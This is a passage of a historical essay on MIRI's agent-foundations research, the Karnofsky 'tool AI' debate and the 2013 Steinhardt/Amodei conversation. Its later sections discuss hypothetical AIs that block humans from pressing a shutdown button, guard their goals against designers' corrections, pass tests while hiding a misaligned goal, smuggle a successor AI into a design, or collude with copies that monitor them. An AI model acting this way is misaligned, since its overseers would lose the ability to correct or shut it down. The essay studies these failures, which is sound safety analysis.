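- Every tautology has a probability of 1.
- Every contradiction has a probability of 0.

Baez thought the third condition was unnecessary. Readers of the LessWrong walkthrough then noticed a larger gap, since nothing in the list makes P(A and B) equal to P(B and A). The obvious repair is to require that equivalent sentences have equal probabilities, which also makes the third condition unnecessary, as Baez thought. If C is a contradiction, "C and C" and "C and not C" are both equivalent to C, so the first condition gives P(C) = P(C) + P(C), and P(C) must be 0.

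Another reader worried that there are too many models to form a set, which might make it impossible to put probabilities on them. The draft's construction avoids this problem by putting probabilities on complete theories instead, since the complete theories in a given language do form a set. The construction goes through the sentences in order and, whenever one is still undecided, adds either the sentence or its negation at random, with the probabilities that P gives them.

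These repairs affected only the presentation, and the main theorem still held. Christiano presented the work at Harvard's logic series on 15 October, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

Yudkowsky also mentioned early hopes for a set theory in which every property defines a set. In ordinary logic this leads to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. In the probabilistic version, the probability that x belongs to a set would equal the probability that x has the set's defining property. He warned that this could easily fail, although MIRI had already promised a paper on an application to set theory.

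Philosophers were studying similar sentences, and in 2013 Michael Caie argued that such sentences can make it rational to have incoherent probabilities. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) approaches the subject through theories of truth in which the truth predicate can apply to sentences that contain it. These theories fall roughly into two families, one without the principle that whatever counts as true in the system is so, and the other without the rule that all the system's theorems count as true. Christiano's system resembles the first family, because it assigns probability 1 to every theorem of T but also to the false sentence L.

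### Logical induction

A coherent assignment can still be a poor guide to mathematics. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* introduces seven short write-ups from the 2013 meeting, including one on Demski's proposal for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences. His method goes through sentences in random order, with simple ones tending to come first. It accepts each sentence or its negation, as long as the choice is consistent with what it has already accepted.

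Suppose we know only that some property holds for exactly 90% of the whole numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰. We choose a number n in that range that has a short description but no known connection with the property. It seems reasonable to give n a 90% chance of having the property, but Demski's method gives it about 50%. Because n's description is short, the method tends to reach it early, when both answers are still consistent with the 90% figure.

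Scott Garrabrant and four MIRI colleagues made much more progress in *Logical Induction* (2016). They described a *logical inductor*, a program that sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the prices act as probabilities. The program must set them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

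This requirement deals with the 90% problem. In a long series of sentences, 90% might turn out to be true, with no pattern that a fast program could detect. If the price stayed at $0.50, a trader could buy one share in each sentence and gain an average of $0.40 per share. The price therefore has to approach $0.90.

To find its prices, the program simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets and looks for prices at which their combined orders cannot make more than a tiny profit, however the sentences turn out. Another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, guarantees that such prices exist, and the program can find a good enough approximation by searching. The theorem applies because a trader's orders must change gradually with the price, so no trader can buy at every price below $0.70 and stop abruptly at $0.70. The logical inductor therefore avoids the liar paradox in much the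 same way as Christiano's system. Its price for "today's price for this sentence is below $0.70" approaches $0.70 over time.

A logical inductor also trusts its later self. Conditional on its price for A being above $0.90 after many more days of computing, it already values A at about $0.90 or more. The theorem gives only partial weight to prices close to the threshold, because an exact threshold would bring back the liar paradox. This is a form of the trust in smarter successors that Fallenstein and Soares were looking for in *Vingean Reflection*.

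The inductor can have some confidence in the consistency of Peano arithmetic. It comes to believe that there is no proof of a contradiction with fewer than n symbols long before it could check all the proofs of that length, but it never becomes certain that there is no proof of a contradiction at any length.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved these properties only in the limit. They gave no useful bound on how long the program takes to reach sensible prices, and the program is far too slow to run in practice. The self-trust theorem applies only to later prices from the same program, whereas a parent AI may build a successor with a different design.

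Using a logical inductor to make decisions raises a further problem. Suppose an agent uses one to choose between $5 and $10, and believes that taking the $10 would earn it nothing, so it takes the $5. A trader who knows better could bet on what the agent would get by taking the $10, but the bet is cancelled whenever the agent takes the $5. No trader profits from correcting the mistake, so the agent can keep making it. The five-and-ten problem can therefore arise without spurious proofs. A designer could have the agent occasionally take the $10 at random, but an agent can learn the wrong lesson when its copies randomize independently, as Slepnev had pointed out about Newcomb's problem.

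## How the work became MIRI's research programme

Christiano's probabilistic system came out of one week's work by four people. Until then, the Singularity Institute had mainly done public outreach, and Yudkowsky had done most of its research. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, executive director Luke Muehlhauser dates timeless decision theory to about 2005, four years before Yudkowsky wrote it up in any detail. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were already working on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009.

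The Institute had also held a decision theory workshop in March 2010. Yudkowsky, Dai, Drescher, Stuart Armstrong and Anna Salamon attended, and about a dozen others came for some of the discussions. The decision theory mailing list grew out of this meeting. Muehlhauser credits the list with much of the later progress on timeless and updateless theories, and says this progress came mostly from people who did not work for the Institute.

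### The workshops

MIRI counts the November 2012 meeting as its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, and it held five more in 2013. MIRI's *Research Workshops* gives the dates, the participants and the results:

| Dates | Place | Participants | Main subject or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Christiano's probabilistic system |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | The FairBot paper and the parametric method for tiling agents |
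| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | A limit on learning mathematics from examples |
| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Reflective agents and probabilities for mathematical statements |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | Seven short reports on the same subjects |

In April, MIRI gathered as many people as it could to work on as many problems as possible. It wanted to learn which problems were tractable and which researchers were good at them. Only five people stayed for all three weeks. The later workshops lasted a week each and had narrower subjects.

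The July group made slower progress. Its main result was about programs that learn general mathematical truths from examples. If a property holds for every number checked so far, such a program should give a higher probability to the property holding for all numbers. The group proved that a program which in the limit gives probability one to every true statement of this kind can end up giving probability zero to some true statements of a more complex kind, in which every number has another number related to it in a certain way.

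In September, Dai, Drescher and Slepnev joined Yudkowsky, Christiano and LaVictoire to work on decision theory. They extended the work on FairBot, made some progress on formalising updateless decision theory, and invented a puzzle called the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem. The Oxford participants included Bas Steunebrink, who had worked with Schmidhuber on self-improving machines.

Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials on its problems, which the participants then worked on together. In July, the group ordered delivery rather than go out to dinner, after one researcher wondered what they would talk about in a restaurant without whiteboards.

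Results from the early workshops took a long time to appear, partly because writing up mathematics is slow. MIRI had also debated whether to publish the probabilistic system, and considered having a similar debate about a result from July. One participant explained that publication is irreversible, so there was little harm in discussing it first. In December the group tried to shorten the delay by writing up its results during the workshop and in the days just after.

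MIRI had expected the smaller workshops to cost about $5,000 each. Thirty-five researchers took part in 2013, and a few others, including Weaver, visited for a first day. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. MIRI ended the year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

### Why MIRI put technical research first

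In April 2013, MIRI announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It thought further outreach might add little, and that groups at Oxford and Cambridge were now doing the same job with far more prestige. It also wanted to do less research on strategy, such as forecasting how AI would develop, because few people could do this well and much of the existing analysis was not written down.

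MIRI distinguished mathematical problems in Friendly AI, such as the Löbian obstacle, from philosophical ones, such as how to work out what humans would want on reflection. Nobody could yet state the philosophical problems clearly, and MIRI hoped to turn them into mathematical ones. One of its precedents was Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, which developed Douglas Hofstadter's informal idea that rational players should cooperate with others who reason as they do.

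Mathematicians could also work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on Christiano's draft within hours of its release.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky gave their own reasons in October 2013, in a conversation with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic), who all had doubts about MIRI's strategy. The transcript, published by Open Philanthropy, shows that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had arrived at the same policy for different reasons.

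Muehlhauser had changed his mind at the start of the year. He thought someone had to start making technical progress and that nobody else would. He also expected the work to teach him things about strategy that he could not learn from armchair reasoning, such as how many designs close to a Friendly AI would be even worse than a paperclip maximizer, and how much extra work it would take to avoid them. Technical problems attracted exceptionally able people more easily than strategy did, and he hoped those people would then think about strategy too. He found that academics took more interest in technical work as well.

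The first year only partly fulfilled these hopes. MIRI found people it wanted to hire through the workshops, and Muehlhauser judged that it had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years. But the new contacts did less independent work than he had hoped. The researchers he most wanted to recruit often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. When asked what the technical research had taught him about strategy, he answered that it had taught him very little so far.

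Yudkowsky's main reason was that safety had to be part of an AI's design from the beginning. He had little hope that, thirty years later, he could approach a project about to destroy the world and give it results that would make its AI safe.

Yudkowsky argued that a designer who starts with a safe overall plan can see which parts need care. A part that only suggests proofs, like the untrusted one in the tiling draft, can work in almost any way as long as it cannot break out and do damage. The parts that choose actions or rewrite the program need much more rigour, because one mistake there could permanently change the AI's goals. Someone who first builds a powerful system out of whatever works might reuse some of the pieces in a Friendly AI, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add a safe plan to the whole system afterwards.

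Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers build differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about what it will do. He also thought that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". If so, the safe design would compete from the start with one that was quicker to build. The argument for early research was therefore strong only if the builders of the first very capable AI would be willing to use the safe design instead.

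### Open Problems in Friendly AI

To recruit researchers, MIRI also needed to tell them what the problems were. It began a series called "Open Problems in Friendly AI". The first number was about how fast an intelligence explosion might go, which Muehlhauser considered a question of strategy. The second was the draft on tiling agents. He counted three other pieces from 2013 as descriptions of open problems:

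- In April, Alex Altair compared decision theories on problems like Newcomb's, in a paper much shorter and more formal than Yudkowsky's.
- LaVictoire and his co-authors described the problem of getting programs to cooperate after reading each other's code.
- In December, Rob Bensinger began a series of posts on *naturalized induction*, the problem of how an AI can learn about a world that contains the AI itself.

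The tiling draft had taken about two months of researchers' time. MIRI tried a less time-consuming approach for naturalized induction. Yudkowsky posted his rough thoughts in a Facebook group, and Bensinger and several others turned them into readable posts.

In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky defended publishing formal models that nobody could build. He compared the tiling draft to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world, so it cannot understand that an anvil dropped on its hardware would destroy it. Yudkowsky thought the model had helped people state this defect precisely. He would consider the tiling paper worth the effort of writing if a reader produced a list of five important properties that his tiling agents lacked.

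This is a reasonable way to start on a confusing subject, but it does not show that the defects people find in such a model will also matter in the AIs people eventually build.

### The agenda of 2014

By 2014, academics who heard about the work were asking for a technical agenda. According to MIRI, they usually asked, "What could my students and I do about it?" Soares had taught himself much of the mathematics from MIRI's list of recommended courses before attending the December 2013 workshop. A year after the workshop, he and Fallenstein wrote the agenda.

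Soares and Fallenstein, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, divided the problems into three groups. The largest, "highly reliable agent designs", had four parts. MIRI later changed the title to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became its name for the whole programme. Most of the agenda goes back to the earlier cases:

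| Area | What an AI would need | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | To learn about a world that it is part of | Naturalized induction, and the requirement that a tiling agent treat its own program as part of the world |
| Decision theory | To choose well when others can predict it or read its code | Newcomb's problem, timeless and updateless decision theory, proof-searching agents, FairBot |
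| Logical uncertainty | To assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved | Dai's "mathematical intuition" module and Christiano's system |
| Vingean reflection | To trust a successor cleverer than itself | The Gödel machine, the Löbian obstacle and tiling agents |
| Error-tolerant designs | To let people correct its mistakes | The argument that an agent protects its goals |
| Value learning | To find out what people want it to do | Yudkowsky's writing on Friendly AI since 2001, and Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper on learning values |

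MIRI published a supporting paper on each of the six areas. *Corrigibility*, the paper on error tolerance, deals with an awkward consequence of the Gandhi argument. An agent that protects its goals will also protect them from its designers, even if the designers made a mistake in writing them. MIRI therefore added to its agenda the problem of keeping goals open to correction.

The last area was the least developed because the 2013 policy had prioritised problems that researchers could already state mathematically.

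### Was decision theory central by accident?

In 2026, Dai wrote that decision theory, and his updateless theory in particular, seemed to have become a central concern in AI safety by a fluke. He thought that in most other possible histories, someone like Yudkowsky would not have existed or would have had other interests. As evidence, he pointed out that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where Yudkowsky had less influence, seemed to show little interest in decision theory as a safety problem. Academic philosophers did study decision theory, but few cared about the updateless version.

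One person replied that the questions become fairly obvious once people think about digital minds and simulations, so ideas like functional decision theory would probably have become popular anyway. The same person said that safety researchers at AI companies do discuss decision theory in private, mainly because copies of a model might collude when one is supposed to be monitoring another.

Dai thought this was much more peripheral than the original concern. Yudkowsky's circle had believed that people had to solve decision theory before building a very capable AI, because otherwise the AI might give in to threats from agents it could only reason about, or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Another participant was surprised that these had been the reasons, and considered these problems much less urgent than stopping an AI from taking over.

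Others defended the early focus as a sensible bet. Before large language models, it seemed more likely that general intelligence had a simple core that someone could write down as an algorithm. Decision theory was a natural place to look for that core, and it also let people study artificial agents mathematically long before such agents existed.

Dai answered that he had been interested in both AI safety and decision theory, but did not connect them until he saw Yudkowsky's hints. He had also accepted the usual academic view that it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He guessed that without Yudkowsky someone might still have invented something like his theory, but that people would have treated it as one idea among many.

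The history supports both sides on different points. Others had worked on similar problems before Yudkowsky's work became MIRI's programme. Muehlhauser found earlier related work for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and Schmidhuber and Drescher had each published before LessWrong existed. But nobody else had combined them into a programme for making AI safe, or had an organisation that would pay for one. The priority MIRI gave these problems does seem to have depended on a few people.

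### What became of the programme

In 2015, MIRI ran six introductory workshops on the agenda's topics: three on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Greene, the philosopher who wanted to test decision theories by experiment, attended one. Garrabrant attended another while at the University of California, Los Angeles. By 2016 he was working for MIRI, and that year he and his colleagues published their paper on logical induction.

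In July 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on machine learning, and said it would divide its research time about equally between the two. The new agenda covered ways to limit how hard a system searches for the best plan and how much it changes the world, and ways to remove its incentive to treat its operators as opponents. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes the range of approaches as partly a hedge, in case some of the problems turned out to be unsolvable in practice.

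The following year, MIRI regrouped its research again. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* uses the heading "robust delegation" for any case in which an agent hands a task to another agent that it needs to trust. A human relying on an AI and an AI relying on its successor were now grouped together. MIRI's list of research workshops ends in July 2018, with a weekend for research interns.

In 2024, MIRI turned to policy and public communication. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe in time, so people would have to slow the development of more capable systems instead. The reader wondered whether staff MIRI had probably hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving the problem could do such different work.

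Research on the old questions continues, including work on tiling by Demski and his colleagues. Dai now sees the main use of this research for AI safety as indirect. He thinks it shows how hard decision theory is, and that people are unlikely to get it right unless they pause or stop AI development.

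## Doubts about whether the research mattered, 2010–2014

Some people who were worried about the risk from AI doubted that the research would ever help anyone build a safe system. In a 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, said he wanted to see more tools for making AI development safer (GiveWell, 2011). He suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it behaves unexpectedly. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because no one knew how far off the need for them might be, and Karnofsky said this was exactly his concern.

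### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend giving money to the Institute. His first objection was that even a carefully checked proof of safety would deserve little trust. If the Institute built a very powerful AI and had a formal argument that the AI's goals were Friendly, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument.

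Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong comment by Dai, who feared that someone would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its definition of safety. Dai pointed out that this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of research on how to prove schemes secure. Karnofsky added that the goals might be right while the AI's model of the world has a flaw that does not show until the AI has greatly changed its surroundings.

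Muehlhauser agreed with much of this in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He said that theory could at best reduce the risk, and listed further ways to fail, such as an AI's values changing for the worse when it revises its basic account of what exists. He thought the objection counted against the Institute only if Karnofsky had a safer alternative.

Karnofsky proposed that AI could run as a *tool* rather than an *agent*. Google Maps, for example, is a tool. It scores many possible routes and displays the best, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. He argued that a tool that displays its reasoning has no reason to mislead anybody, because its instructions don't tell it to bring about a result. If very capable AI can run as a tool, people could use it to work out how to build a safe agent, and its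 help might make all earlier work on Friendliness "moot".

This threatened the research on self-modification in particular. The Institute expected a powerful AI to come about by rewriting its own code, and to be an agent. Karnofsky doubted both, for three reasons:

- Self-improving algorithms had not led to many "explosions" in software so far.
- People could stop a process of self-improvement after a set number of rounds and get another tool at the end.
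- The relevant abilities would probably arrive with or after very capable AI, so the same software could first serve as a tool.

Yudkowsky replied in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a tool sounds safe only when it is described in English. To write the program, someone has to specify how it finds out what the user wants, predicts the consequences of a plan, searches for plans and explains them. Explanation alone is hard, because a full account of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move would be a tree of billions of positions. If the program is instead designed to select explanations that make the user's beliefs more accurate, it is selecting them for their effect on a person, which is close to what the designers wanted to avoid. He concluded that building a tool would require much the same expertise as building an agent.

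He conceded that if people could build a very capable AI without self-modification, which he thought unlikely but not impossible, the Institute would put less emphasis on recruiting people experienced in reflective mathematics and would not spend further time on reflection. So by his own account, the kind of work that led to tiling agents depended on an assumption that Karnofsky rejected.

The objection applies less to decision theory, because leaving the decision to a person does not remove the problem. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that a tool has to predict what would follow from each action it might recommend. This can mean predicting either what would happen if people took the action or what would happen if *this computation* recommended it. The difference matters if someone facing Newcomb's problem always follows the tool's advice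 and Omega has run a copy of the tool to make its prediction. A tool that treats the contents of box B as fixed recommends taking both boxes, and the person gets $1,000.

Other readers thought that people would build agents regardless, because agents are faster, as with trading programs and autopilots that act without human approval. Muehlhauser made a similar point: even if six teams are careful enough to build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent. But Karnofsky had already argued that this did little to support the Institute's research. A programmer who ignores ordinary caution and launches an agent to get ahead of rivals, he reasoned, would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought security measures were a better response to such people than theory.

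According to Muehlhauser, the main concern behind Karnofsky's third objection was that later developments would make early research irrelevant. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute was not betting on one design and wanted a team of specialists who could judge, among other things, which research was likely to remain useful. Karnofsky answered that a broader mission is harder to criticise but also gives donors less to judge it by, so the Institute would need stronger evidence that its people were exceptional. He was right, because an argument for having experts does not show that any particular theorem they prove matters.

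### The conversation of October 2013

By the following year MIRI had committed itself to mathematics, and Karnofsky arranged a meeting to find out why. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. The three had often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted it, and Yudkowsky rewrote the statements of his own position. The participants edited and paraphrased the full 62-page transcript, so it does not always give their exact words.

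Steinhardt began with three disagreements. He did not accept that researchers generally recognised reflection as an important problem in AI. He was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He was also less convinced than MIRI that safety had to be part of the design from the beginning. He described a sliding scale in which the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's development they can add it.

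Amodei shared the last of these doubts. He asked whether Yudkowsky would refuse to put a hypothetical Google vision system into a Friendly AI if it recognised objects about as well as a human does but used statistical methods that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he would happily use it, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the module only formed beliefs and did not choose actions. He accepted nearly all the machine learning of the day on the same terms. But he limited this approval to the computing power of the time, and said he would worry much more about the same algorithms on a computer the size of the moon.

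### Testing or proof

The longest argument was over whether statistical testing could ever show that a powerful AI was safe. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees within their exact scope. If a thousand items from a barrel had worked, and everything in the barrel came from the same process, he would trust the next one too. Probability theory supports this, because before anyone draws an item, the chance that the first thousand work and the next one fails is at most 1 in 1,001. A single failure among 1,001 items is equally likely to turn up in any position.

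That calculation is valid only if the next item is like the others. According to Yudkowsky, this condition fails when an AI becomes far more capable, because its circumstances change in many ways that nobody could test beforehand. He described an AI that has made people happy in 10,000 trials by making them smile. Its programmers conclude that it pursues happiness, but once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them.

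Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible because they thought an AI with such a brittle grasp of the difference between smiles and happiness would not become capable enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference perfectly well, but the programmers had misunderstood its goal because they had inferred it from its behaviour. Steinhardt then pointed out that the world changes all the time, so any system that stays useful must already cope with change. He asked why the change to superhuman ability should be a different kind of problem. Yudkowsky admitted that it was fundamentally similar, and said this was why there was any hope at all.

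Steinhardt's argument holds for failures that make a system less competent, since those show up early and developers fix them. It does not cover the case Yudkowsky had in mind, in which the system works well by every measure its developers have until it gets an option it never had before. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together, because many AIs that could end the world would first make some crippling mistake about how the world works. Yudkowsky replied that competence is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

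His other reason for wanting something stronger than tests was that small risks add up over many rewrites, which was also the reason for the work on tiling agents. Steinhardt objected that he seemed to want a theorem prover in place of statistics. Muehlhauser compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the comparison supported his own position, because a Mars rover works in an unusually empty environment and much of its safety comes from assuming that no disturbance exceeds a certain size.

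Yudkowsky's position was narrower than Steinhardt had supposed. He thought logic was a poor way to describe the outside world, which an AI would have to handle with probabilities. The proofs would be about the AI's own reasoning. An AI might prove, for instance, that it expects a rewrite to improve its probabilistic reasoning, without each rewrite adding an independent chance of error. He said it might be impossible to prove even that the AI's approximations would get no worse with each rewrite. He would gladly have accepted a statistical guarantee of 99.999%, but doubted that testing could provide even 90%.

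This makes the disagreement smaller than it looked, but Yudkowsky's proposal still has a gap, because a proof about how an AI reasons does not show that its designers described the right goal. The programmers in his example would have made their mistake however well the AI reasoned.

### Why wrong values are harder to correct than wrong beliefs

Steinhardt asked why Yudkowsky worried so much more about an AI's values than about its beliefs, since both could start from a rule in the program and develop from there. A programmer could write a "meta-utility function", a rule for working out from evidence what the AI should want, and the AI would learn its goals the same way it learns everything else.

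Yudkowsky answered that "reality bites back" against false beliefs. If an AI believes that objects fall upward, its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. But if an error alters a tenth of its utility function, no observation will reveal it, even though the other nine tenths are intact, because a desire for paperclips, for example, is not a false belief about paperclips.

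This is the Gandhi argument from the designers' point of view, and Steinhardt's suggestion answers only part of it. If the AI's goal is to do what certain people want and it gets their wishes wrong, it will sometimes predict their behaviour badly and so have a reason to reconsider. A mistake in the rule that tells it to care about their wishes would not give it such a reason. Yudkowsky expected that finding the right rule would be about 10% of the work on Friendly AI, and that the other 90% would be building the rest of the system so that the rule kept working through self-improvement.

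Steinhardt thought commercial developers would have strong reasons to work on systems that learn goals. Researchers already had programs that inferred from an expert's driving how much the driver valued smooth roads over slippery ones. Yudkowsky was unimpressed because people had sorted the road surfaces into types beforehand. When he asked who was working on the general problem, Steinhardt did not know of anyone. Yudkowsky said he expected the answer to be the same in thirty years.

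### What the Löbian obstacle was for

Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI saw the Löbian obstacle as something people would have to overcome before they could build a safe AI. Yudkowsky told him that it was "not a big obstacle to AI". Steinhardt had heard him say this before and thought he meant a small obstacle, but Yudkowsky meant that it might not be an obstacle at all, because a real AI might use an approach in which it never arose. He valued the problem as a precise example of something nobody knew how to do, and as a way for other people to start on reflection.

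He acknowledged that much of the programme might come to nothing. He said it was "probable in the first place" that the obstacle itself would prove irrelevant, and plausible, though sad, that the work on it would teach nothing about reflection in general. He thought it less likely, but possible, that self-modification was the wrong way to think about AI. He would be astonished only if the intelligence explosion turned out to be the wrong thing to worry about.

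LessWrong readers had raised related doubts in their 2013 discussions of this research. They suggested that ordinary learning is already a form of self-modification, which systems manage without proving anything, that Löb's theorem need not constrain an AI in practice, and that different work might be worth more. Yudkowsky's remarks in October bear on each of these points. He distinguished learning something new within a fixed set of algorithms from changing the code, where a mistake can affect everything that follows. This distinction is reasonable for a program whose behaviour depends mainly on its code, but much weaker for one that relies mainly on what it has learned. He largely agreed with the critics about Löb's theorem.

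Steinhardt was much more excited by a problem he had heard from Christiano: how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire the utility function it is supposed to have but does not know. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI learns what a species wants by studying its members' brains, without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains. He said he could list many such problems, but none as precise as the Löbian obstacle.

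Amodei thought that academics needed only a description of a problem in English and a reason to care, since they know how to formalise it once they understand it. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that. He believed he had to solve between half and four fifths of a problem before anybody else would finish it. His policy risks favouring problems that are easy to state over problems that matter. The January after the meeting, Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he would make the case for AI safety differently, by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems do and to people's growing reliance on autonomous ones (MIRI, 2014). Muehlhauser had once written a draft along those lines, but some people were not excited by it.

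### The shutdown button

Towards the end, Yudkowsky asked, as a test, for a description of an agent that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt first proposed a program that reads a digit every thousand steps and halts if the digit is 1. Yudkowsky said this described the machine and not the agent, which would build itself a new machine without that feature as soon as it could.

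Steinhardt then proposed an agent that maximizes utility while always obeying the rule that it halts when the signal comes. Yudkowsky asked what it would do if it saw a hand moving towards the button. It would block the hand, because the signal would then never come and the agent would not have broken the rule. Steinhardt agreed, and concluded that the full problem depended on others that people should solve first, such as how to describe an AI as part of its own environment.

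This exchange is the best evidence in the transcript for Yudkowsky's way of working. Each attempt at a precise statement exposed a specific failure within minutes, and a general discussion of "keeping humans in control" would probably have missed both failures. But Steinhardt never accepted that a capable AI would have to be the kind of agent the problem assumes. He thought classical decision theory, with its expected utilities, was a bad framework for AI.

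### A tool that builds its own successor

Karnofsky still held the view he had put forward in 2012. He thought Friendly AI was so hard that nobody had a chance of solving it without help from much better AI, and that trying to solve it beforehand by pure theory was "kind of weird". Yudkowsky replied that AI might progress too fast to leave time for getting such help, and that the AI providing it might not be safe either.

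Yudkowsky imagined asking such an AI for a design that would let people cure malaria. The design would work, but it would also contain the beginnings of a second AI, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought that people would catch this by asking the first AI to print its predictions, since a world with an extra AI in it soon looks different from a world without one. Yudkowsky said this could fail if someone had stopped the system from looking more than a year ahead, believing this made it safer. Amodei concluded that their real disagreement was over how hard it is to make an AI's reasoning transparent, and how much effort developers will put into it. Yudkowsky accepted that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, this would be the reason.

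Karnofsky also thought the problem was too big for MIRI and needed a whole academic field, as string theory has. Muehlhauser said it was reasonable to object that a nonprofit could hardly build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic about a public field if he could see how everyone might learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

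### Dai's doubts

Dai came to share that last worry about decision theory, and mostly stopped working on it because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. A paperclip maximizer would benefit just as much as a Friendly AI from sound ways to bargain with other AIs and to preserve its goals through a rewrite. Yudkowsky estimated that 90% of the work he had in mind consisted of building a reliable AI that could hold any goal, which makes the worry worse. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky's group that people could use knowledge about Friendly AI to build other kinds, and that this was a reason to consider doing some of the work in private. Secrecy reduces that risk, but it also means that fewer people look for mistakes.

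Dai also doubted that anybody could trust a decision theory as the final one. His own updateless theory had needed a repair within six months. Such repairs are ordinary progress in most fields, but the need for them is a serious difficulty here because a reflectively stable AI would also keep any error its designers had missed. MIRI's decision in 2014 to study how people could correct an AI's mistakes was a sensible response, though it implied that the rest of the agenda would probably not produce a design people could trust without correction.

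### The predictions and AI in 2026

Several claims from 2012 and 2013 are specific enough to compare with what has happened since:

| Question | The sceptics | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| What will advanced AI look like? | Steinhardt: logical approaches are unlikely to reach human level, and statistical ones can be very robust | A *Friendly* AI will need lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent utility function |
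| Can people build an AI that just answers questions? | Steinhardt and Amodei: fairly plausible | A version without goals would take some 50 years longer than Friendly AI |
| Will commercial AI learn abstract human concepts? | Steinhardt: commercial demand will push research on learning goals forward | It will stay well below human levels of abstraction, and a sudden jump may follow |
| Will AI below human level do much to build later AI? | Steinhardt: no | Humans and AIs will build advanced AI together |

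The leading systems of late 2026 are neural networks that companies train on very large amounts of data. They do not choose actions by searching for proofs, and nobody has proved that they will keep any particular goal. Steinhardt was right about which methods would succeed. Yudkowsky wrongly suggested in the conversation that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing around.

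This outcome does not settle whether a *safe* AI needs a core that its designers can reason about exactly. Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser had predicted that the first very capable systems would have one, and Muehlhauser had expected a kluge of machine learning. The outcome does bear out Karnofsky's fear that theory done in advance would not fit the AI people built. Yudkowsky was willing to accept opaque modules as long as they only formed beliefs and a more rigorous part of the system chose the actions. In a language model that acts as an agent, one network does both, so there is no separate part for the theorems to apply to.

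The sceptics also did better on language and concepts. Commercial models answer questions in ordinary English and handle concepts far more abstract than slippery roads, and these abilities developed over a series of products rather than in one jump. Companies train the models partly on people's judgements of their answers, so work on learning goals did not take thirty years to begin. But Steinhardt himself had conceded that an AI could have a concept of what people want without that concept guiding its actions, and Yudkowsky had warned that the easiest concept to learn is what makes people approve, including whatever fools them. A model's fluency about human values does not disprove either point.

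Karnofsky and his critics were each right about tools and agents for a different period. The first widely used language models mostly produced text for a person to read, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies then let the models run programs and act on the results, for the reasons his critics had given in 2012. This required only a small change, which counts against his hope that people could easily keep tools and agents separate.

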